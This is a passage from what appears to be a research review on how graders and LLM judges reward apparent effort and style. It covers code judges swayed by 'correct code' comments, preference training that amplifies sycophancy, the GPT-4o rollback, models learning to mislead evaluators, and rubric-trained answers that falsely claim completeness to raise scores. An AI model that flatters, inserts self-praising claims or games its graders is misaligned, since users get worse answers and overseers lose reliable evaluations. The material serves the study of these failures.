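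Participants wrote their own prompts, so the answers differed, but random assignment makes it unlikely that those who waited longer got better answers. About 31% of the people who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the model was thinking. Participants in *Watching AI Think* also commonly described a chatbot's thinking time as effort, either to understand their feelings or to produce a good suggestion. This roughly matches the prediction that visible activity raises grades for diligence more than for correctness, though the effect is only about a third of a point.

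An accident on compar:IA produced a much larger effect. From March 2026, when a visitor entered an opening prompt that a model had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to replay a stored answer or generate a new one. The developers meant replays to appear gradually, like new answers, but the server cut the pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer.

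Replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points. The comparison of 57% with 29% comes from 265 texts that received votes in both forms. When the same text appeared all at once, voters were also 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Voters chose these labels to explain their votes, so they may not have believed that any particular statement was false. But the wording was the same, so these differences are clear evidence that something other than the text affected the grade.

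It is less clear that perceived effort was the cause. Text that appears gradually may seem to have taken more work, and Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Buell and Norton in which people valued a travel website more when it displayed its search for flights. But gradual text may also be easier to read. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment with AI writing tools in which the highest-rated texts appeared slightly faster than people normally read.

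The results for slow answers don't settle the matter, because both explanations predict them. When a busy server slowed down answers that were already appearing gradually, voters did not detectably favor them. For a doubling of the wait, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. This counts against the idea that people simply reward time spent, but it doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues, who delayed the first word and then kept the pace constant.

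The penalty for replays was 19 points for short answers and 48 for long ones. We would expect this pattern if display mattered more for work that is harder to check, but the estimate for short answers is imprecise and a direct test for a trend with length was inconclusive. The random draw also covered only prompts that visitors repeated, including simple ones such as asking for the capital of France, so the penalty could differ for original questions.

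Chen and colleagues suggest showing people the same answer at the same pace and telling half of them that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If knowing this made people care less about how the answer appeared, they had probably been rewarding apparent effort. If it made no difference, ease of reading would be the better explanation.

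## Code that looks careful but fails its tests

Quality is hard to hold fixed in studies of written answers, because nobody can say exactly how good an essay or a chat reply is. Code is easier, since running it shows whether it works, however careful it looks. If an LLM judge that only reads code gives a high score to a patch that fails all its tests, the judge must have rewarded something other than working code.

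Code can pass its tests without working. For *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), Crupi, Tufano and colleagues checked the tests in the CoderEval benchmark before using it. They found nine Java problems where an empty function passed and another 17 where a function that only returned a default value passed. Tests also miss things that developers care about. According to *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), LLM judges tend to give readability too little weight in code completion, and in chat they typically reward generic explanations where developers prefer ones that fit their situation. A test result is therefore good evidence about whether code works, but weaker evidence about whether a developer would want it.

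LLM judges that read code without running it have often missed faults. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight older judges that Crupi and colleagues tested, accepted half of the wrong implementations. But a judge can miss a bug for other reasons, so an error rate alone doesn't show that the code's careful appearance misled it.

### The Faros audit

Faros AI sells a service that replays a company's past engineering tasks on different models. The service uses a rubric judge because the tests for old tasks often no longer run. Faros's audit of that judge is a first-hand report on its own product.

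For the audit, Faros AI used tasks with working tests, starting with 217 feature requests from SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, that seven models had attempted. Average scores on failed patches ranged from 0.68 for Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 to 0.87 for Gemini Flash 3. Some of that spread is legitimate, since better models' failed patches tend to be closer to a working solution. The company then kept only the patches that passed none of their tests. On these, a model that had solved 16% of the tasks averaged 0.86, higher than a model that had solved 33%, even though the stronger model's failures looked closer to working when the company reviewed them by hand.

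A patch can earn most of a checklist's points without working. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues built a similar judge, which marks each checklist item as met or not and weights it from 1 to 3 (*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, 2026). If the weights add up to 20, a patch that misses one item of weight 3 still scores 0.85, even if the code can't work without that item. In their experiments, failed patches often scored about 0.4 to 0.5. They lost points for unnecessary edits and missed requirements, but usually kept points for items such as leaving existing tests alone. A failed patch can therefore deserve some of its score, so the evidence of style bias in the Faros audit is the difference between models rather than the high scores themselves.

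That difference may also arise because a model that solves 16% of tasks fails at many that a better model solves. Those tasks are probably easier, and a failed attempt at an easy task may satisfy more of its checklist. Comparing the two models on only the tasks that both failed would remove this problem, but Faros AI doesn't report doing so. It did look for patches that were nearly right but failed every test for a mechanical reason, such as a broken import. These were only about 1% of the high-scoring failures on a second benchmark, where it had kept full test logs.

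The second benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people have screened. Faros AI collected patches from 15 coding harnesses, which are the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. Average scores on patches that passed no tests differed by up to 0.35 between submissions. For two base models, the company could compare the average scores of failed patches from different harnesses:

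| Harness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Tools | 0.62 | – |
| SWE-agent | 0.47 | 0.40 |

For both models, the gap between Agentless and SWE-agent is 0.21. Faros AI considers this its strongest test because the model stays the same. But besides style, a harness affects which code the model reads and how it checks its work, so one harness's failures may come closer to working than another's.

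The company's comparison of four current systems is more convincing on this point. The systems had similar ability, solving between 58% and 68% of the selected tasks, but their average scores on patches that passed no tests differed by up to 0.10. The highest average went to a system that solved 60% of the tasks, and the lowest to one that solved 66%. Ability can't explain that order, though with only four systems, chance may account for some of the difference.

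### Editing the failed patches

Models whose failed patches scored higher than expected tended to write more careful-looking code. This overscoring correlated with logging at 0.71, error handling at 0.54, comment lines at 0.50, files changed at 0.36 and helper functions at 0.32. If these figures come from the seven models in the first benchmark, even the largest is weak evidence, because with seven models a correlation that strong would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

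Faros AI then edited failed patches while leaving their broken logic alone. The change in the average score was as follows:

| Edit | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Add neutral comments, or comments that repeat the task's wording | −0.009 |
| Add comments claiming that the patch is correct and complete | +0.003 |
| Remove the model's own comments | −0.006 |
| Add logging, error handling and comments to Python patches | −0.05 |
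| Make similar additions to TypeScript and JavaScript patches | −0.07 |
| Make similar additions to Go patches | −0.03 |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. In the Python test, each patch gained about nine logging lines, four error-handling wrappers and five comments. The patches lost the most points on checklist items about staying within the task's scope, and patches with larger additions lost more points. Unchanged patches scored almost the same when the judge graded them again.

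These edits show that a developer can't raise the score by pasting in signs of effort. They don't quite show that the judge penalizes the signs themselves, because unnecessary code makes a patch slightly worse and may deserve a lower score. Logging that a model writes as part of its solution may also look better than logging that another model inserts later. But logging can't account for much of the overscoring, since it appeared in only about 3% of real failed patches, compared with about 10% for error handling.

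Faros AI concludes that the judge's scores depend on the overall structure of the code, such as how a model breaks up a problem and which abstractions it chooses. The company acknowledges that it reached this conclusion by elimination. Nobody tested it directly by rewriting one model's failed patches in another model's style and comparing the scores. The company also did not test every alternative, and differences in task difficulty or in how close the patches came to working could still explain part of the gap. The name "effort halo" is slightly misleading, because none of the signs of effort that the company added raised scores.

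### Why other judges fell for a comment

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* that very crude edits could make LLM judges more lenient. They took short programs people had written for beginners' programming contests, 200 correct and 200 incorrect in each of five languages, and removed all the comments. They then made edits that didn't affect what the programs did, and asked judges whether each program was correct. The table shows how often four judges accepted incorrect Python programs.

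| Judge | No edit | Comment saying "correct code" | Random 24-letter variable names | One unused function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 31.0% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 18.1% | 17.2% |

A two-word comment raised acceptance of wrong programs by 12 to 25 percentage points. With Gemini as the judge, variable names made of two or more random letters also raised acceptance, even though such names make code harder for a person to read. Longer names raised it further, while one-letter names lowered it. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may take long names as a sign of sophistication.

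Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across judges and languages, but adding many did. Adding eight made the programs more than five times as long. Gemini's acceptance rate then rose to 53% for incorrect programs and from 80% to 89% for correct ones, so the padding made it more lenient in general.

The two studies agree more about padding than they first appear to. Faros AI added fewer than twenty lines to a patch, which is closer in size to one unused function than to eight. Extra code is also more clearly a fault in a patch, which should change only what the task requires, than in a contest program, which only has to print the right answer.

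The real conflict is over claims of correctness, which barely affected the Faros judge. The form of the question probably explains much of the difference. A judge asked whether a program is correct can take the comment "correct code" as a direct answer, but the same comment is little help in deciding whether a patch handles a particular input or changes a particular file. The choice of judge may matter as well, since Moon and colleagues used judges from 2024 and early 2025, and Faros AI doesn't name its own.

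Difficulty of checking doesn't explain the conflict. The workplace research suggests display should matter more when work is harder to check, but the claim affected judgments of short contest programs and not of patches to large projects. Researchers could settle the question by giving the same judge the same edited code twice, once with a checklist and once with a request for a single verdict.

Some judges also see the agent's account of its work, and the evidence on whether this misleads them is mixed. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a model that used a patch and the agent's record of writing it to predict whether the patch was correct. When the model wrongly approved one patch, its attention was highest on passages where the agent said that the fix worked and that it had handled edge cases. That is a single example, and attention is weak evidence of what caused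 a decision.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, ran a better test by randomizing whether judges saw the agent's final message. Seeing it had no detectable effect on how often they accepted failed patches. A record of the work can also be useful, since the model Jain and colleagues trained chose working patches less often when given only the code.

### Reviewers that can run tests

An obvious remedy is to let the judge run the code. Asking it to predict test results instead helps much less. When Moon and colleagues had Gemini write test cases and reason through them without running the code, the "correct code" comment still raised its acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 under the ordinary prompt. The test-writing prompt also made Gemini stricter overall, so it rejected more correct programs.

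Running tests helps identify working code only if the tests are good. Jain and colleagues compared ways of choosing among 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. A method that ran model-written tests picked a working patch for 43.7% of issues, and one that only read the patch and the agent's record did so for 42.8%. For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked incorrect ones. Combining the two methods produced a working pick for 51% of issues, which suggests that they make different mistakes.

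*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports a similar benefit for code review. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could explore the whole repository and run code. The comparison added both abilities at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) shows how much current AI reviewers still miss. In the study, three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches to Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests or a later check against the official fix. The models could read the code and write and run their own tests. They reviewed every patch at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work the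 model does before answering.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted (low / medium / high) | Correct patches rejected, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 2 / 7 / 4 |

More effort helped all three models, although the difference between low and high is less certain for Sonnet. Opus made almost all of its improvement by medium effort. Its typical number of test runs rose from one at low effort to two at medium, then stayed at two. This doesn't show that the extra tests caused the improvement, because every reviewer had the same tools and effort also changed how long they thought. At low effort, Opus ran no tests in 23 of its 90 reviews and Sonnet ran none in 34, although both could have. Whenever a model skipped thinking altogether, it approved the code.

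In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect and approved the patch anyway. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, because a model that checked the stronger tests judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue didn't require the behavior the failing test checked for. With those 32 excluded, the benefit of high effort over low is no longer clear for any of the three models. The exact rates deserve some caution, since no person checked that model's judgments and Shen develops a product that uses AI reviewers to approve code.

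The patches in this study differed in many ways besides appearance, so we can't tell whether looking careful helped the wrong ones get accepted. Faros AI hasn't tested judges that run code. Repeating its audit with such a judge would show whether style offsets shrink when the judge can see the code fail.

### When style changes a ranking

The Faros judge still separates strong models from weak ones. In an earlier validation, Faros AI ranked models by the scores of their failed patches, and this ranking correlated at 0.94 with the models' true ability. With the checklists that Raghavendra and colleagues built, patches that passed their tests outscored failing ones about 89% of the time.

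Style matters when models are close. Faros AI estimates that its judge can reliably tell models apart when their average scores differ by at least 0.07, which corresponds to about ten percentage points in the share of tasks solved. It now treats smaller differences as ties. Style bias mainly affects failed patches, so it shifts the average more when models fail more often. Suppose a judge scores one model's failed patches 0.10 higher than another's but scores their working patches the same. The first model's average is then 0.04 higher if both models solve 60% of tasks, which counts as a tie, but 0.08 higher if both solve only 20%, which ranks it above an equally good model.

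The offset matters less when a judge picks the best of several patches that one model wrote for the same task, since they share roughly the same style. To rank two close models, Faros AI runs real tests on a small sample of each model's work, estimates each model's offset and adjusts the scores. In held-out tests, this recovered most of the ranking accuracy lost to the style effect.

The sample has to come from the model that the company is judging. Li studied 35 versions of one coding agent, with the same harness but different models and settings, and found that judges were more likely to accept failed patches from more capable versions, even on the same task. Reusing an old correction is therefore risky. Suppose an old and a new version both solve 60% of tasks, and a judge accepts 90% of working patches from each. If it also accepts 50% of the old version's failed patches and 60% of the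 new one's, its overall acceptance rates are 74% and 78%, a false gain of 4 points. Correcting the new figure with the old error rates gives (0.78 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50), or 70%, which increases the false gain to 10 points. In Li's data, reusing the previous version's correction raised the typical error in a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

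## How preference training turns a grader's bias into a model's habit

A mild bias in a grader can become a strong habit in a model trained on its grades. If voters choose the cheerful answer 64% of the time, the trained model may be cheerful in nearly all of its answers rather than in 64% of them, because training favours whatever scores higher, even if only slightly. How common the habit becomes depends on how strongly the developer holds the model to its old behaviour during training, and on how often the model was cheerful before.

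### From votes to a reward

Graders compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits the reward model's score for each answer, r, to predict their choices:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model from Arena's ranking, applied to single answers instead of whole models. It gives an answer a 50% chance of winning when the two rewards are equal, 73% when its reward is 1 higher, and 88% when its reward is 2 higher. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 5 to every reward leaves these chances the same. Rearranging the formula shows that r_A − r_B is the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

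Suppose two answers are equally good, one of them is cheerful, and the cheerful one wins 64% of the time. To predict that, the reward model has to give cheerfulness a bonus of

w = ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.575

The bonus w corresponds to c in the earlier model of grades. The 64% is Arena's win rate for very positive answers against neutral ones. For illustration only, we assume that tone caused all of it.

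### The policy that training aims for

The developer next trains the policy to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to some prompt, and π₀(y) the probability before this stage of training. The policy should maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new policy gives. The larger β is, the more heavily training penalizes drift.

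The best policy has an exact formula. Both terms are averages over the same answers, so the objective is the average of r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). Now define another policy,

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* turns the objective into β ln Z − β KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are the same. So the best policy is π*: the starting policy, with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

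To see what happens to a yes-or-no signal, write the reward as q + ws. Here s is 1 for answers that show the signal and 0 for the rest, and q is everything else that the reward model responds to, including quality. Add up the new probabilities of all the answers with the signal, and divide by the total for those without it. If q is independent of the signal under the starting policy, its contribution cancels, which leaves

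odds after = odds before × exp(w/β)

With w = 0.575 and β = 0.25, the multiplier is about 10. If the starting policy was cheerful in 10% of its answers, training raises the odds of a cheerful answer from 1:9 to about 10:9, which is about 53% of answers.

The result depends only on the ratio of w to β. If half of the 0.575 came from better content, the share would rise to 26% instead of 53%. When β is 1 and the starting policy is cheerful half the time, the trained policy is cheerful 64% of the time, the same as the voters' preference. From that starting point, any smaller β exaggerates the preference.

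Real training only approximates this optimum, and developers rescale their rewards, so 0.25 is not an estimate of any developer's setting. A developer who trains on rubric scores replaces r with the judge's score, and the rest of the derivation still applies.

### Why cheap signals grow first

Graders usually care more about whether an answer is right than whether it is cheerful. But training multiplies the starting policy's odds of producing a behavior, and a model can be cheerful far more easily than it can solve a hard problem. Suppose the starting policy solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, and graders prefer a correct solution to a wrong one 90% of the time, which is much stronger than their preference for cheerfulness.

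| β | Cheerful answers (10% at the start) | Correct answers (0.001% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.08% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 97% | Over 99.9% |

As the penalty weakens, cheerfulness rises first and correctness catches up later. In practice, correctness may never catch up, because reinforcement learning only learns from answers that the policy produces. If the developer samples a batch of 16 answers to each prompt, 81% of batches will contain at least one cheerful answer, but only about one in 6,000 will contain a correct solution. A cheerful opening also suits almost any prompt, whereas solving one problem may not help with the next. The table also assumes that graders can recognise a correct solution. If they can't, they will reward it less than cheerfulness.

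Training can still improve quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the change in any yes-or-no behaviour is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's frequency under the starting policy. A model that already gets a problem right half the time will therefore improve quickly if the grader can recognise correct answers. For the same reason, a model that almost never endorses a particular falsehood will hardly start doing so, even if the reward model favours agreement.

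### Testing the mechanism

Shapira and colleagues study agreement rather than cheerfulness, and they do not assume that the signal is independent of quality. In their analysis, agreement with a user's false belief increases whenever exp(r/β) is higher on average among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. When β is large, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. When β is small, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if the typical agreeing answer scores lower than the typical correcting one.

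Agreement can therefore also win a majority of votes without earning a higher average reward. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time but beats the tenth, an excellent one, only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of votes overall. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, so a reward model that fits these votes gives agreement a slightly lower average reward than correction. Graders who sometimes recognise an excellent correction can thus offset much of a mild preference for flattery.

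Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of them. On those prompts, a developer using these reward models would be training the model to confirm the user's mistake.

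A model then answered each prompt several times, and the answer with the highest reward was kept. As the number of answers grew, the selected one agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The model itself stayed the same, so the reward must have caused the change. In a separate comparison, a model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users' mistakes more often than it had before that training.

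### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users and too readily validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, and that this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because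 such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

This could happen without either signal getting worse. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 0.3 for flattery and user feedback adds 0.6. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the net reward for flattery is 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12, and training makes flattery rarer. If user feedback makes up 40%, the net reward is +0.06, and flattery becomes more common.

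OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also tested the new model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had just become a training reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing that users were rewarding the wrong thing. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded positively.

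This is strong evidence that a round of training can make a widely used model more sycophantic, but weaker evidence about which change was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the new reward. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training becomes more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT's users do. The preference data on agreeableness support this conjecture only for high-stakes claims.

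### The Llama 4 entry on Arena

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced the Llama 4 models on 5 April, advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. The version that people could download was different. LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's matchups, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

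The downloadable version ranked 35th when Dwarkesh Patel asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about it in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg*. Zuckerberg replied that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. He added that optimising too much for such benchmarks had led Meta astray, because it hadn't produced the best product or the most use. Zuckerberg had a reason to play down a disappointing rank, but his account fits the derivation, in which a developer can add a style that voters like without making the model more capable.

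Meta hasn't said how it tuned the experimental version, so nobody outside the company can tell which habits led people to vote for it. The emojis probably didn't, since Arena's voters don't seem to reward them. They may have been a side effect of rewarding another trait. Training raises the probability of whole answers, so if a model's cheerful answers tend to contain emojis, rewarding cheerfulness will also produce more emojis.

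A developer can also exploit voters' tastes without further training, by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one voters like best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Meta's competitor Cohere, counted 27 private models that Meta tested on Arena before the Llama 4 release. LMArena defends private testing as a way for developers to learn what people prefer, including "what tone feels more human". It also argues that models can't prepare for its votes, since about 70% of each month's prompts are new. New prompts are a reasonable defence against memorised answers, but a model can still give a long, cheerful answer to a prompt it has never seen.

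### Rewards that cannot detect a wrong answer

The 2024 study by Wen and colleagues became the standard evidence that preference training teaches models to fool people. Training raised approval with little gain in correctness, and it made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The table covers only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
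|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story | Reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a story | Reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. They used their full three minutes on the stories from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

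Later work found that the reward was worse than the paper had made it seem. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) reports that the reward model never received the story that each question was about. The policy received only the beginning, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. Under those conditions, the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, the reward model couldn't have detected it if it had, and a persuasive argument was about all that could earn a reward.

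They reran the version with the Arena-trained reward model, this time using a newer language model that could reason before answering and showing the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, which it had done in the original setup, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result.

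In a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that they had withheld the story deliberately, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. The second point has some force, but even a person with three minutes can look up one suspicious quotation, which this reward model had no way to do.

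The critique covers one of the three settings and doesn't repeat the human study, so it leaves open whether people would accept more wrong answers from a properly trained model. It weakens the programming result less than the one it covers. About a third of the programming prompts were cut short, but Fluri and his colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this and a tight limit on program length explained most of the effect. The two sides' results are compatible on the main point, that models became more accurate when the reward depended on the truth and more persuasive when it couldn't.

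*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different measure. After preference training, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. On a test called Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. These simultaneous increases don't prove that the misleading language led to the higher ratings.

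### Paying for effort on purpose

Some developers reward effort deliberately. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with two rewards. An automatic checker gave the first for a correct final answer. The second went to answers that explored more, whether or not they were correct, and in its simplest form it just rewarded more intermediate steps. A long failed attempt therefore received a small reward, while a long successful one received the full amount.

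Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 23% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved by 10% on problems from the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. The extra text wasn't the only reason, because the original Llama model scored 61.8% when it used the same number of tokens on several attempts and took the most common answer, compared with 73.4% for the trained model. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the effort reward, because the models were also trained with the correctness reward.

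The models' change in behaviour is better evidence for the effort reward. Every model trained with it began to backtrack, check its work and try alternatives in both mathematics and coding, while only one model did so with the correctness reward alone, and only in mathematics.

One of the published examples asks for the probability that a three-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 4. The model trained on correctness alone left out the case where the middle digit is 0 and answered 2/9. The model also trained with the effort reward was more careful. It listed all ten possible endings and reached the right answer, 1/2, by its seventh step, but then continued to step 23, mostly repeating checks of what it had already found.

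This worked partly because a language model can use the steps it writes, such as a list of ten cases, to find the answer. A claim of effort like "I double-checked this", added to a finished answer, doesn't change that answer. Length also couldn't affect the checker's verdict. If a person or an LLM judge had decided which answers were correct, the model might have learned to write steps that looked thorough instead of steps that helped.

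### Habits that come from earlier training

A model can be wordy or cheerful before anyone trains it on preferences. It first learns from an enormous amount of human text, and developers then usually train it to imitate example answers. OpenAI uses responses "written by humans or existing models" for this step. If those existing models were already effusive, the new model can pick up the habit without any grader rewarding it again.

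Several studies show that training before the reward stage also shapes a model's habits. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested learned their tone by imitating rewritten conversations, without any reward. In the story task from Wen and colleagues, the policy already chose option B 88.5% of the time after imitation training, before receiving any reward. Fluri and colleagues' copies of that policy chose B about 98% of the time after reinforcement learning. The correctness reward produced backtracking in only one of the models that Ye and colleagues tried, so what a model learned in pretraining must affect which habits a reward can bring out.

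Imitation can also teach a model what wins votes. Without using a reward stage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. An LLM judge then compared the copies' answers with a Llama model's on Arena-style prompts.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama | General knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
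| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly. But the study didn't measure tone or length, so the models may have learned something other than style. They had also been trained on the kinds of questions Arena's users ask, and many of those questions recur from month to month.

The derivation allows for both sources. In logarithms, it becomes

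ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + w/β

The first term on the right comes from pretraining and imitation, and the second comes from preference training. With the same grader and the same β of 0.25, a model that starts out cheerful in 1% of its answers ends at 9%, and one that starts at 50% ends at 91%. The difference between the finished models comes entirely from the earlier stages, though someone who sees only those models might attribute all of it to the grader.

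To separate the two, a developer would need to measure the habit after each stage, then repeat the preference stage without rewarding the signal. If the habit still grew, something other than that reward would be responsible. Shapira and colleagues came closest, because they changed only how strongly the reward influenced the choice of answer. No published study seems to have followed displays of effort or enthusiasm through every stage of training, so it remains unknown how much of a current model's cheerfulness comes from its graders.

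## Rubric training and answers that claim to be complete

Claims of completeness are easier to trace to a grader than cheerfulness is. In an October 2026 experiment, three quarters of one model's answers to science questions contained remarks about their own correctness or compliance with the rubric, and the LLM judge used in training gave those answers high scores. When the same judge regraded the answers without giving credit for such remarks, the model's average score fell by half.

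### From verdicts to a reward

In *OPD Before RL*, each question has its own rubric, and the LLM judge's yes-or-no verdicts on the criteria become a reward as follows:

reward = (sum of w_j × g_j over all criteria) / (sum of the positive w_j)

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and g_j is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so meeting it lowers the reward. The reward is at most 1, and serious faults can make it negative.

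For example, one question in the RubricHub Science dataset asks how the pH of water depends on temperature. One criterion gives 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and is not always 7. Another gives 9 for mentioning that the ionisation of water absorbs heat, and a third gives 4 for noting that people should report pH with the temperature. If these were the whole rubric, an answer that met the first and third would earn 14/23, or 0.61. Suppose the model added "This answer fully explains the role of heat" and the judge accepted that as meeting the second criterion. The reward would rise to 1, although the answer still didn't mention that ionisation absorbs heat.

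The policy writes several answers to each question, and training compares their rewards. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, describe the calculation in a common method called GRPO:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four answers are identical except that one adds the false sentence, that answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. These numbers would be the same if the sentence had gained only 0.01 points, because the calculation divides by the standard deviation of the scores. A judge that slightly overrates a claim can therefore teach the model to make it when the answers otherwise differ little.

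The penalty for drifting from the starting policy may do little to prevent this. *OPD Before RL* used a β of only 0.001. At that value, the formula for the best policy in the previous section multiplies the odds of a claim worth 0.01 points by about 22,000, though training stops long before reaching that optimum.

### Answers that describe themselves

*OPD Before RL* compares two ways of preparing a small student model for rubric training. In both, a larger teacher model can see the rubric but the student can't. In the first, the teacher writes whole answers and the student learns to imitate them. In the second, the student writes its own answers and learns, at each token, to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Both students then train on rubric rewards from the same judge, Qwen3-32B.

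| On science questions, after 600 steps of rubric training | Imitated whole answers | Matched probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged for claims about themselves | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Original average score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Average after regrading flagged answers | 0.404 | 0.889 |

A keyword and phrase search flagged answers that mentioned the rubric or described their own correctness, structure, length or numerical content. The judge then regraded only the flagged answers, with instructions not to give credit for claims alone. In the first recipe, these answers lost an average of about 0.57 points.

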